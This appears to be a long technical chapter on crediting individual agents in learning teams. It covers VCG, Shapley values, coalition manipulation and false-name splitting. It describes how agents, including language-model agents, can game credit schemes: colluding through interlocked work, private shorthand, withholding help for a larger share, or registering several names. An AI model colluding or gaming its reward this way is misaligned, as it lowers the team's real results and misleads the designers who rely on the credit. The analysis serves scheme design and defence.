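Economists arrived at nearly the same formula while solving a different problem. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a company whose head makes decisions using information from division managers. A manager paid only on the division's own profit may gain by lying, for example to get more of a scarce resource. Groves instead pays each manager the division's profit, plus the profit the head expects the other divisions to make given everyone's messages, minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the manager's choices, so each manager tries to maximise the whole company's expected profit and has an incentive both to report truthfully and to decide well.

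Groves compares this with profit sharing, the economic counterpart of the shared reward. Both schemes work if the head can observe every division's profit. Profit sharing needs less information, but everyone's pay falls when one manager chooses badly. The proof assumes that each manager acts separately.

The best-known mechanism of this family, called VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, subtracts the best result the others could have achieved without the agent, which leaves the agent's marginal contribution. This closely resembles a difference reward but differs in three important ways.

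First, a VCG mechanism collects reports and makes the decision itself, and honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. But agents in training choose their own actions, and the best action depends on what their teammates do, which is why the two-methods game can have two equilibria.

Second, VCG's counterfactual lets the remaining agents rearrange themselves. Without A, a planner would tell B to work independently, and B would fill all ten orders. Each interlocked worker would then get a credit of 9 − 10 = −1, and each independent worker would get 0. B can therefore no longer make A look indispensable by working in a way that needs a partner. But to use VCG, the designers need to know the team's best arrangement without each agent, and they are training the agents partly because they don't know the best arrangement.

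Third, Groves's payments depend on the benefits people report, whereas a team's credit can depend on a measured result. Even with nothing subtracted, Groves's formula is open to collusion, because two participants can raise each other's payments by exaggerating their benefits. Under a shared reward, agents would have to fill more orders to raise each other's reward.

The economic version matters again when different companies supply the agents and each has its own interests. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers paying language-model agents according to their estimated contributions. It treats VCG as a target to approximate and leaves open whether any similar guarantee holds when the estimates are noisy and the system does not find the best arrangement. VCG payments also generally do not balance, so someone has to cover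 a deficit or absorb a surplus.

### Green and Laffont on coalitions

*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) examines how far better design can protect such a mechanism from groups. It considers a yes-or-no decision about a public project. Each person states what the project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the stated values add up to zero or more. In the version the paper studies most closely, anyone whose statement changes the decision pays a tax equal to the loss this causes the others, based on the others' stated values.

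Suppose three people value the project at −3, +1 and +1. If all are honest, the sum is −1 and the project does not go ahead. If the two supporters each say +3 instead, the sum is 3 and it does. To work out the first supporter's tax, the mechanism adds the other two statements, −3 and +3, and gets 0. That is enough for approval, so the first supporter appears to have changed nothing and pays no tax. The same is true of the second. Each supporter gains 1 and the opponent loses 3.

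Each supporter's exaggeration protects the other in the counterfactual, just as each interlocked worker's method makes the other look indispensable. The supporters risk misjudging the opponent, however. If the opponent says −5, the project still goes ahead, but each supporter's statement is now decisive, so each pays a tax of 2 for something worth 1.

Green and Laffont prove two impossibility theorems for mechanisms that choose the project exactly when its true total value is not negative. The first, which Bennett and Conn proved independently, is that no such mechanism can make honesty the best choice for every possible coalition. The second is that no such mechanism can make honesty best both for individuals and for all coalitions of one particular size, whatever that size is. For example, a designer cannot protect against both individuals and groups of five, even by accepting the risk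 from pairs.

These theorems concern reported values, so they do not rule out a safe credit scheme based on measured results. The shared reward is one.

The designer can remedy this by treating each coalition as one participant, provided they know who is colluding with whom and no one belongs to two coalitions. For difference rewards, this means removing the whole coalition at once in the counterfactual and giving every member the resulting credit. With both workers absent, the two-methods team earns 0, so each agent's credit is 10 for independent work and 9 for interlocked work. In the damage example, removing both agents leaves a return of 10, so each agent's credit for repaired damage is −1.

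The drawback is that the members of a group no longer have separate credit, and each has to learn despite the noise the others cause. If the group is the whole team, each agent receives the shared reward minus a constant.

Green and Laffont also offer some reassurance. In a large population, a few people rarely decide the outcome, so the expected gain from lying together shrinks. They assume that the statements of everyone else add up to a normally distributed total, and show that a profitable small coalition becomes very unlikely as the population grows. "Small" here means fewer members than the sixth root of the population, which is ten people in a million. (Their introduction says the square root, but the proof supports only the sixth root.)

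They also found that each member's best lie is to state roughly the coalition's average value multiplied by the number of members. People who have not talked to each other would have to guess how many others are lying. But colluders with the same values need no side payments, because their taxes rise and fall together.

This reassurance does not carry over to difference rewards in general. Suppose a company runs 500 pairs of agents, each pair with its own ten orders, and the team return is the total number of orders filled. If one pair switches to interlocked work, each member's credit still rises from 0 to 9, because the other 998 agents add the same number of orders to the real and imagined returns. The gain shrinks in Green and Laffont's setting because everyone contributes to one decision. Most large teams divide up their work, so a pair can control most of what would happen to its own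 share if one member were missing.

### What protection costs in auctions

VCG auctions have the same weakness. Suppose a buyer needs one delivery, and two carriers can make it at costs of 10 and 12. If both bid their costs, the auction gives the job to the cheaper carrier and pays it 12, the other carrier's bid. If the second carrier agrees to bid 50 instead, the first receives 50 for the same delivery. The second carrier is like the standby agent that lets its readiness lapse, except that it can ask for a share of the money.

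Collusion can also change who wins. Kudva and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, give an example with three identical items and five bidders, who value an item at 1, 70, 101, 102 and 103. With honest bids, the top three win, and each pays 70, the highest losing bid. The total value to the winners is 306. If the bidders with values of 101 and 103 collude and the first bids 0, the items go to the bidders with values of 70, 102 and 103, the price falls to 1, and the total value falls to 275.

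The colluders' combined profit rises from 64 to 102, while the seller's revenue falls from 210 to 3. As in the damage example, one colluder makes a sacrifice. The bidder who drops out gives up a profit of 31, so the other has to pay that bidder at least 31 in compensation. Worse outcomes are possible when bidders want different combinations of goods. Chen, Micali and Valiant cite a result by Ausubel and Milgrom that two well-informed colluders can reduce both the total value and the seller's revenue to zero.

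According to Kudva and Aswani, the only truthful auctions fully safe from collusion are those with posted prices, where each bidder gets a fixed take-it-or-leave-it offer. These can be very inefficient, because the seller sets the price without learning from the bids. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* similarly concludes that a buyer has to offer a fixed price per unit when suppliers can exchange money and goods. In both cases, the fixed price protects against collusion because no bidder can influence it, but it can't use the information in the other bids. Replacing the counterfactual term in a credit scheme with a constant involves the same trade-off.

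Kudva and Aswani's own design is meant to keep some of that information. It uses software to guess which bidders are colluding, runs VCG among the others and offers the suspected colluders a posted price. The auction gives up some total value and revenue because some items may go unsold. Honest bidding is guaranteed only if the software identifies the colluders correctly.

A second form of the design serves the apparently honest bidders first. In simulations with 110 bidders and ten items, when 90% of the bidders colluded, revenue under ordinary VCG fell to 49% or 39% of its collusion-free level, depending on how the bidders' values were distributed. With perfect detection, the new design kept at least 93% or 80% for the same distributions.

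In the worst case, mistakenly treating an honest bidder as a colluder reduced the total value more than missing a colluder did. For a team of learning agents, a similar design would give suspected groups joint credit and everyone else ordinary difference rewards. A wrongly suspected pair would still have the right incentives but would learn more slowly, while a colluding pair that the designers missed would keep its whole gain.

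## Shapley values: the total is fixed, but shares can be moved

Interlocked workers gain credit under difference rewards because total credit can grow while the team return falls. The Shapley value prevents this by dividing a total fixed by the team return among the agents. The team can then raise its total credit only by increasing its return, but a single agent may be able to increase its own share at the team's expense.

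### How the Shapley value divides credit

The formula, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, starts from the worth of every coalition, meaning every possible group of agents. In a learning team, the worth v(S) of a coalition S is the return when its members act as they actually did and all the other agents take the null action. In a team of n agents, agent i's credit is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

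The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out agent i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount it adds by joining S. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i. Two agents can join in only two orders, so if the team earns nothing when both are absent,

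A's credit = ½ · v(A) + ½ · [G − v(B)]

Half of this is what A would earn alone, and the other half comes from A's difference reward.

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, restate Shapley's result that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' credits add up to the worth of the full team.
- **Null player:** an agent that never changes the worth of any coalition gets nothing.
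- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- **Additivity:** if the worth of every coalition is the sum of two parts, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the two parts.

Efficiency protects the scheme against manipulation by the whole team. The agents divide the actual return minus the return with everyone absent, and in a single decision they cannot change that second amount.

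That protection fails if the algorithm adds up Shapley credit step by step. As with difference rewards, the remedy is to remove the agents from the start of the episode onward.

### The two-methods game

Two independent workers each get ½ · 10 + ½ · (10 − 10) = 5. Two interlocked workers each get ½ · 0 + ½ · (9 − 0) = 4.5. Switching together to the fragile, interlocked arrangement therefore lowers each worker's credit by 0.5, whereas under the difference reward each gained 9.

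| Credit of A, credit of B | B independent | B interlocked |
|---|---|---|
| **A independent** | 5, 5 | 7.5, −2.5 |
| **A interlocked** | −2.5, 7.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

However, the scheme is not individually aligned. If both agents interlock and A switches to independent work, the team return falls from 9 to 5, but A's credit rises from 4.5 to 7.5. B then gains by switching too, and the return rises to 10. In this game, the misaligned incentive leads the pair to stop interlocking, whereas the shared reward and the difference reward would both have left them interlocked.

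### How one agent can profit at the team's cost

In other games, the same incentive leads agents away from the best arrangement. Suppose two agents have to write a report. If they cooperate, each writes half and the report is worth 10, but half a report is worth nothing. Either agent can instead write a shorter report alone, which is worth 8 whether or not its partner takes part.

If B cooperates, A's choice has these results:

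| A's choice | Team return | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Go solo** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Going solo costs the team 2 and raises A's Shapley value by 3. The difference reward correctly favours cooperation.

B has the same incentive to go solo. If both do, the team still has only one usable report, worth 8, and each agent's Shapley value is 4. Each agent does better by going solo whatever the other does, so they end up with 4 each when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents could escape it by agreeing to cooperate. Coordination by the whole team therefore helps here, although it is harmful under difference rewards in the two-methods game.

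To see where the incentive comes from, look at which parts of the two-agent formula A can affect. B's worth alone does not depend on A's action, so A's choice matters only through

½ · [G + v(A)]

A therefore gains from any action that raises its worth alone, v(A), by more than it lowers the team return, G. If the agents take turns improving their own credit, ½ · [G + v(A) + v(B)] rises. In the two-methods game, this quantity is 15 for independent work and 4.5 for interlocked work. In the report game, it is 5 if both cooperate, 8 if one goes solo and 12 if both do.

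Shapley credit thus rewards agents for being able to manage without each other. This helps the team when self-sufficiency has no drawbacks, but not when the best result requires specialisation. In a team of n agents, the actual team return has a weight of only 1/n in the part of an agent's credit that its action can affect. The remaining weight falls on hypothetical smaller teams.

Treating the Shapley value as a baseline method does not solve this, because the Shapley value includes the agent's worth in partial teams, and the agent's action changes that worth.

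### Holmstrom's problem of dividing a fixed total

Even without the distortion from partial teams, dividing a fixed total weakens incentives whenever helping has a downside that only the helper bears. Holmstrom analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for workers who share what they produce. "Moral hazard" here means that others cannot observe how hard each worker tries, so pay can depend only on the team's output.

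Suppose an agent can check a teammate's work. Checking raises the team return by 8, but a penalty for long outputs subtracts 3 from the checking agent's reward. Under the shared reward, the agent gains 8 − 3 = 5 by checking. If four agents divide the return equally, its net gain is 2 − 3 = −1, and it learns not to check.

No other way of dividing the return solves the problem for everyone. An agent weighs costs and benefits correctly only if its credit rises by 1 whenever the team return rises by 1. But the budget condition in Border's *Moral hazard in teams* requires the shares to add up to the output, here the team return, at every level of output. When the return rises by 1, the shares together rise by only 1, so two or more agents cannot each receive the full increase.

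Holmstrom proposes letting someone outside the team run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) notes that such a contract can produce the best effort levels if the workers care only about their average pay, but in general does not if they dislike risk. In a firm, someone has to cover the deficit or keep the surplus. Credit in training is only a number, so the designer can give every agent the full team return without anyone covering a deficit. A standard policy gradient also maximises average credit, so risk aversion need not be a problem.

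The argument shows that fixing the total weakens individual incentives. It does not imply that every variable total is open to collusion, and the shared reward is one that isn't.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models respond to such shares. A model could take a local reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to look up a hazard that only its partner needed to know about. A successful lookup earned the team a bonus of 1, which the two agents divided. With a fee of 0.10, the lookup was worth making for the team however the bonus was split, but the model itself gained only if its share was above 45%.

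GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra changed their behaviour close to the predicted share across nine fees, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 chose the lookup more than half the time at every share tested. Fable 5 chose it in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Malenfant tells the models the payoffs and does not train them on the shares, so these results show how models respond to stated incentives. Training on the same credit could change the behaviour of a model that starts out helpful.

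### Why a cleverer fair division cannot fix it

In the report game, no credit rule that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and the null player axiom can be individually aligned, whether or not it uses the Shapley formula. When both agents cooperate, symmetry and efficiency force a split of 5 and 5. When A goes solo, B adds nothing to any coalition, so the null player axiom gives B nothing and efficiency gives A all 8. A therefore gets more credit by going solo, even though the total falls from 10 to 8. The difference reward avoids this problem by giving up efficiency. Equal division keeps efficiency and is individually aligned when effort has no private cost, but it gives credit to agents that did nothing.

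*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives a parallel result for blame. It divides up the gap between the best return a team could have earned and its actual return. For each group of agents, it calculates how much the return would have improved if the group had played as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before, rather than imagining the group as absent. The Shapley version averages each agent's contribution to that improvement over all the orders in which agents could join the group.

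They want blame to be "performance-monotonic", meaning that an agent that improves the team return, with its teammates' behaviour unchanged, should never receive more blame. The Shapley value fails this requirement in a small game. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 0 and the other 2, and 0.9 otherwise. B chooses 0:

- **If A also chooses 0**, the team loses 2. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss by choosing 2, so each gets a blame of 1.
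- **If A chooses 1**, the team earns 0.9 and loses only 1.1. But B can no longer improve the result, so A gets all 1.1 of the blame.

A has helped the team and receives more blame as a result. The proof uses only the efficiency, symmetry and null player axioms, so it applies to every blame method that satisfies all three.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also examine the Banzhaf index, which averages the same marginal contributions but gives every coalition equal weight. With two agents, it equals the Shapley value, so it fails in the same game. In larger teams, the agents' blame can also add up to the wrong total. If any two of three agents together could have prevented a loss of 10, the Banzhaf index assigns each agent a blame of 5, for a total of 15 instead of 10.

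Their alternative, "average participation", takes the improvement each possible group could have made and divides it equally among those members who matter in at least one group. It then averages over all the groups. In the small game, A's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when it chooses 1, as it should. In general, though, an agent that improves the return is guaranteed not to receive extra blame only if the same agents matter before and after the change. The blame assigned also usually adds up to less than the full loss, which can leave agents with too little reason to improve.

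A simulation showed the same difference between the methods. One agent moved through a grid, and a second could override its moves at a penalty, using a model of how the first agent behaved. The second agent should get the least blame when that model is correct. It did under average participation and under marginal blame, which blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

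However, average participation does not stop an agent from manipulating its share of credit. Applied to the coalition worths in the report game, it gives A about 1.67 for cooperating and 5.33 for going solo. When credit is calculated, the agent's actual choice also determines how much the imagined partial teams earn. The blame calculation replaces that choice with the best one, so the choice does not affect how well the agent's groups could have done.

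Marginal blame is safe in this respect for the same reason as the difference reward. It equals the return the agent's best action would have produced minus the actual return, and the agent's actual choice affects only the actual return. But when any one of several agents could have prevented a loss alone, marginal blame assigns the whole loss to each of them.

### What a group can gain from an outsider

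Efficiency stops the whole team from inflating its credit, but a group within it may still be able to take credit from members outside the group. The group's total is the team return minus the outsiders' credit, and each outsider's credit depends only on its own marginal contributions. So if the group leaves the team return unchanged, it can gain only by making outsiders look less useful.

Basteck and Huettner's "reallocation-proofness" requires that a group cannot gain by moving worth among its members, provided the group's total worth and every outsider's marginal contributions stay the same. The Shapley value satisfies this because the total credit is fixed and the outsiders' credit does not change, so the group's combined credit cannot change either.

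Their example has three forms of advertising: search, display and email. Email alone puts customers off and has a score of −10, but it works well with search. The managers of email and search want to increase their combined credit, and claim that 12 points of their joint effect belong to email alone. They can do this in two ways:

| Coalition | Original score | Internal shift | Shift that also affects display |
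|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| **Email and display** | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| **Email and search** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **All three** | 54 | 54 | 54 |

Under the internal shift, display still adds 11 points when it joins email, so it keeps its credit, and email and search together gain nothing. In the last column, display seems to reduce email's score by 1 instead of adding 11. This 12-point drop affects only one of the six joining orders (email, display, search), so display loses 12/6 = 2 points of credit, and email and search together gain 2. The total score is 54 throughout.

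The other requirement, "weak coalitional monotonicity", is that a group should not gain when its own worth falls and all other worths stay the same. For instance, suppose email and search understate their joint score as 34 instead of 40. Display then appears to add 6 more points when it arrives last, which happens in two of the six orders. Display's share therefore rises by 2, and the combined share of email and search falls by 2.

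Basteck and Huettner prove that, except in teams of two, where other rules also qualify, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both requirements together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. The nucleolus, a well-known alternative that helps keep groups from breaking away, satisfies all of these conditions except reallocation-proofness.

The theorem supports the Shapley value against certain manipulations, but going solo isn't one of them. Going solo changes both the full team's worth and A's worth alone, and neither requirement covers both changes at once. Basteck and Huettner also note that the Shapley value satisfies "strong monotonicity", which means an agent's credit cannot rise if all its marginal contributions fall or stay the same. This deters simple underperformance, but it doesn't apply when A goes solo, because A's contribution when alone rises from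 0 to 8 while its contribution to the full team falls from 10 to 8.

### Why only equal division survives the stronger requirement

Strong reallocation-proofness, a condition from Basteck and Huettner, requires that a group never gain by changing how well its individual members work with outsiders when the outsiders' worth on their own and the worth of every coalition containing the whole group stay the same. They prove that, except in teams of two, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it.

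With three agents, let B and C be the group. They can change any worth except A's worth alone, their own joint worth and the worth of the full team. If no such change can alter their combined credit, A's credit can depend only on those three numbers. Now suppose a second game in which every agent alone has A's worth, every pair has the joint worth of B and C, and the full team has its original worth. The three agents are interchangeable in this game, so each must get a third of the total credit. The three numbers that determine A's credit are the same in both games, so A must also get a third in the original. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

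Equal division gives each agent the shared reward divided by the number of agents, so the designer can fully prevent this kind of manipulation only by giving up individual credit.

### Which manipulations an agent can carry out by acting

The managers in the advertising example misreport scores. Learning agents usually don't report scores, because the scheme calculates each coalition's worth from their actions. An agent therefore has to act differently to change a coalition's worth, and one action can change the worth of several coalitions at once. An agent cannot change the worth of a coalition that excludes it, as long as the scheme removes the agent before its first relevant action.

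Agents can, however, carry out the profitable version of the advertising example by choosing how to communicate. Suppose A and B write drafts, and C checks them. A draft is worth 4 unchecked and 10 checked, and A and B together produce no more than either would alone. C alone produces nothing. Normally, C can check either writer's draft without the other writer.

Now A starts using a shorthand that only B can explain, and B starts using one that only A can explain. When all three are present, C gets the explanations it needs, and the document is still worth 10. But if either writer is absent, C cannot check the other's draft.

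| Writers' choices | Team return | Shapley values of A, B, C | Difference rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both write plainly** | 10 | 3, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 6 |
| **Only A uses shorthand** | 10 | 2, 5, 3 | 0, 6, 6 |
| **Both use shorthand** | 10 | 4, 4, 2 | 6, 6, 6 |

This is collusion, since the writers gain credit and the team earns nothing extra. They gain 12 in total under the difference reward but only 2 under the Shapley value, and those 2 must come out of C's share.

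The arrangement is also harder to sustain under the Shapley value. Using shorthand lowers a writer's own credit by 1, whatever the other does, so each would prefer that only the other used it. They need something more to keep the agreement going, such as a training process that selects them for their combined credit. Under the difference reward, a writer that switches to shorthand raises its partner's credit without reducing its own.

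Agents could also move work around within a group, but the group gains nothing if outsiders remain equally useful. If the group makes itself less capable without an outsider, it loses credit, because the outsider's share rises. All these calculations assume a fixed list of agents. An agent that can register under several names has another way to change its share.

### Choosing between tasks

Distributed welfare games show how these incentives work when each agent chooses one or more resources, such as projects or roads, and each resource produces a benefit that depends on who uses it. Marden and Wierman's *Distributed Welfare Games* (2013) treats the agents' reward functions as a choice the designer can make to get good behaviour from the whole system. The designer can use a marginal contribution rule, which gives each agent its difference reward, or a Shapley rule, which divides each resource's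 benefit among its users.

Suppose project X is worth 10 whether one or two agents work on it, and project Y is worth 4. If both agents choose X, the team earns 10 and each agent has a Shapley value of 5. If one agent switched to Y, the team would earn 14, but that agent's Shapley value would fall to 4, so it stays on X. Under the difference reward, its credit would rise from 0 to 4, so it would switch.

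The bar experiment by Wolpert and colleagues can be read as a test of the same problem. Equal division, which did worst there, is the Shapley rule for the bar because everyone who attends on the same night is interchangeable. Fixing the total can therefore greatly reduce performance even when no group colludes.

The Shapley rule and the marginal-contribution rule both guarantee a stable outcome, in which no agent gains by switching alone. *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games* (Gopalakrishnan, 2013) proves that, for a broad class of cost-sharing games, any rule that always guarantees a stable outcome is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value calculated on some set of benefit functions. Any such rule is also equivalent to a generalised weighted marginal contribution calculated on another set.

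Under both forms of credit, when one agent improves its own credit, a single quantity for the whole team also rises, so improvements by one agent at a time must eventually stop. That quantity is the team return under the difference reward, but under the Shapley value it also includes the worth of partial teams. Agents credited by Shapley value can therefore stop at a point that is poor for the team, as they do when both choose project X. Gopalakrishnan describes the designer's choice as one between Shapley values, which make the total easier to control, and marginal contributions, which are easier to compute.

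### Estimating Shapley credit during training

Ten agents can form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, and thirty can form more than a billion, so computing exact Shapley credit is practical mainly in small teams, including some teams of language models. In larger teams, designers estimate it from a sample of coalitions.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic to estimate the coalitions' returns. They simulate an agent's absence by replacing its action with zeros in the critic's input. For each agent at each time step, they sample five coalitions and average the agent's marginal contributions to them. An earlier method, SQDDPG, trained a separate network to estimate marginal contributions and assumed that agents act one after another, which is often unrealistic.

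In StarCraft II battles with three ranged and five close-combat units on each side, the sampled Shapley method won 90% of games on average, compared with 80% for the best competing method, 3% for COMA and 1% for SQDDPG. On a harder map, the sampled Shapley method won 20% and the best competitor won 5%. It did worse than several competitors on a map where each side also had one very powerful unit, winning 60% compared with 90% for the best method. Li and colleagues suggest that agents on this map needed individual skill, especially in attacking the powerful unit first, more than cooperation.

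These results show that Shapley credit can help agents learn to cooperate despite its flawed incentives. They don't show whether any agent gave up some of the team's success for a larger share, because the comparison measures only the team's performance. In the battles, an agent that abandons its teammates may also do badly alone and so gain little.

Sampling can weaken the protection that a fixed total gives against manipulation by the whole team. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may slightly violate efficiency and symmetry. If the scheme samples separate coalitions for each agent, the estimated credits generally do not add up to the correct total in any one update. If it also selects every coalition with equal probability, the average estimate approaches the Banzhaf index, whose total is not fixed.

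Sampling whole joining orders avoids this. This method starts with everyone absent, adds the agents one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the change in return when it joins. These changes add up to the return with everyone present minus the return with everyone absent, so the total is right even after a single order. For a team of ten, one order requires eleven returns. When a critic estimates those returns, the credits add up to the critic's predicted total, which may differ from what the team earns.

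## Can an agent gain by splitting into several?

Every counterfactual credit scheme described so far assumes a fixed list of agents. An agent that can change the list may therefore be able to raise its credit while doing the same work.

The set of agents in a team of language models often changes during a task. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a main agent creates sub-agents as it needs them and chooses each one's instructions, context, tools and model. On open networks, one person can register many agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Economists call the use of several names for gain false-name manipulation, and security researchers call it a Sybil attack.

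### Splitting into parts that are all needed

Suppose a team earns 1 if A and B both do their part, and 0 otherwise. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/2, because the second agent to join adds 1 and each agent joins second in half of the possible orders. Each agent's difference reward is 1, because the team would earn 0 without that agent.

Now A divides its part between two names, A1 and A2, so that the team needs both of them as well as B. The work and the return stay the same. The three names are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and A collects 2/3 in total. The team earns nothing if any of them is missing, so each has a difference reward of 1, and A collects 2 in total.

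Under the Shapley value, A's gain comes from B, whose credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the difference reward, B loses nothing and the total credit grows from 2 to 3. Interlocked workers in the two-methods game can gain in the same way, because neither can complete anything alone. If one of them splits into two necessary parts, its Shapley total rises from 4.5 to 6 and its difference-reward total from 9 to 18.

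In 2005, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues used the same split in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* to prove that no rule can treat interchangeable agents equally, distribute the whole return and remove every incentive to use false names. Any rule with the first two properties must give each agent 1/2 before the split and each name 1/3 after it, so the agent that splits gets 2/3 in total. Equal division, the only efficient and symmetric rule to pass Basteck and Huettner's strongest test, therefore rewards the use of false names.

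*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves a narrower theorem about the Shapley value. No scheme can give every name its exact Shapley value and also be safe from false names, even if every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and adding a member never lowers a coalition's worth.

### Copies and spares

A could instead create a redundant copy of itself, so that the team needs B and either copy. If one copy is absent, the other takes over, so each copy's difference reward is zero and A's total falls from 1 to 0.

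The table shows A's total credit in this game for several arrangements. It includes the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition equal weight.

| What A does | Shapley value | Difference reward | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works under one name** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Splits into two parts, both needed** | 2/3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| **Splits into three parts, all needed** | 3/4 | 3 | 3/8 |
| **Makes two copies, either sufficient** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
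| **Splits into three parts, any two sufficient** | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |

As with interlocked work, the difference reward favours parts that cannot work without each other, and discourages keeping a spare.

Under the Shapley value, the effect of copying depends on the game. Only the first copy to join the team adds anything, and the more copies there are, the earlier the first one tends to join. Joining early hurts A here, because A adds nothing until B has joined, but it helps an agent that contributes most to a small team. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when contributions shrink as the team grows, an agent's total Shapley value never falls as it adds exact copies. The first added copy brings the largest gain, and with more copies the total approaches what the agent would earn alone. In the two-methods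 game, an independent worker who adds one copy raises its total from 5 to 6.67, and with many copies the total approaches 10.

Han and colleagues also propose a "robust" Shapley value that gives small coalitions less weight. It removes the gain from copying, but it can leave part of the team return undistributed. An agent still gains by splitting into necessary parts, because the largest coalitions keep their full weight.

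### How much a split can gain

Burnat and Davidson extend the example to a team of n agents who are all necessary. If one of them splits into k necessary parts, its share of the return rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Its credit is therefore multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1)

In a team of two, splitting into two multiplies an agent's Shapley credit by 1.33, and splitting into ten multiplies it by 1.82. In a team of ten, the same splits multiply it by 1.82 and 5.26. The gain is greater in the larger team because more teammates give up part of their shares. Under the difference reward, splitting into k agents multiplies the credit by k, whatever the size of the team.

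An agent gains nothing from this split under the Banzhaf index. A necessary part makes a difference only to the coalition that contains all the others. Each extra part doubles the number of possible coalitions, which halves the weight of that coalition. Splitting into k parts therefore multiplies the agent's total credit by k/2^(k−1), which is 1 for two parts, 0.75 for three and 0.5 for four.

Splitting into two leaves an agent's total Banzhaf credit unchanged in every game, as long as the two parts together can do exactly what the agent did before. But splitting into three can increase the total. In the last row of the table, each of A's three parts matters whenever B and exactly one other part are present, which raises A's total to 3/4.

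The protection also depends on using the "raw" index, whose credits need not add up to the team return. If the designer rescales the credits so that they do, the three necessary names get 1/3 each and the agent again gains from the first split. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows that when players' votes have different weights, a two-way split can almost double a player's rescaled index or greatly reduce it.

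Under the Shapley value, too, an agent can lose by splitting into too many parts. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example in which a player with a share of 1/2 raises it to 2/3 by splitting in two, but gets only 1/6 after splitting into five.

### Charging for each name

A fixed charge for each additional name limits how far it pays to split. Under the Shapley value, going from k necessary parts to k + 1 raises the agent's total by

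(n − 1) / [(n + k − 1)(n + k)]

In a team of two with a return of 1, an agent that splits gains 1/6 from its second name, 1/12 from its third and 1/20 from its fourth. If each extra name carries a charge of 0.1, the agent therefore does best with two names, and if the charge is above 1/6, it does best not to split at all. Under the difference reward, each further necessary name adds another 1, so the charge would have to be as large as the whole team return to prevent splitting.

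The training objective in *AOrchestra* already includes such a penalty, which can count tokens, tool calls, delay and money. A higher penalty deters false splits more strongly, but it also discourages the main agent from starting useful sub-agents.

Designers sometimes have the opposite problem, because an orchestrator (the model that assigns the work) can get stuck doing everything itself. For this reason, the Chinese company Moonshot included a bonus for starting sub-agents when it trained its language model Kimi K2.5. This bonus can lead to what its developers call "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. To prevent this, they added a reward for subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

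### Giving credit to clusters instead of names

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to calculate credit for clusters of related work, whatever names it arrives under. They developed it for markets in training data, where each seller submits examples and receives a payment based on how much they improve a model. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compare the submitted items, and link any two that the evidence suggests are the same thing. The evidence might be nearly identical content or a record of a common source.
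2. Treat all items connected by links as one cluster.
3. Replace each cluster with a standard version, for example by keeping one of several identical items.
4. Calculate Shapley or Banzhaf credit with the clusters in place of the agents.
5. Divide each cluster's credit among the names that submitted its items.

An owner gains nothing from using false names if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if the owner's names together receive the same share of each cluster as the owner would have received under a single name.

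Equal division within a cluster can break the second condition. If an owner shares a cluster with one honest seller, each gets half, but the owner can get three quarters by appearing under three names.

In the main experiment, eight simulated sellers each owned 60 examples, and a simple classifier learned from them. When one seller made near-copies of its examples and spread them across two names, its total Shapley payment rose to 1.74 times the honest amount. Calculating credit over clusters reduced this to 0.96 times, so the manipulation no longer increased the seller's payment.

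Mistakes in the clusters can make clustering worse than doing nothing. Burnat and Davidson introduced errors into correct clusters and divided each cluster's credit equally among its names. When they removed 40% of the true links, the seller's gain rose only to 1.13 times the honest amount. When they added false links between different sellers at a rate of 40%, it rose to 2.46, compared with 1.71 without clustering. At a false-link rate of 20%, dividing the credit according to the number of distinct items from each name lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

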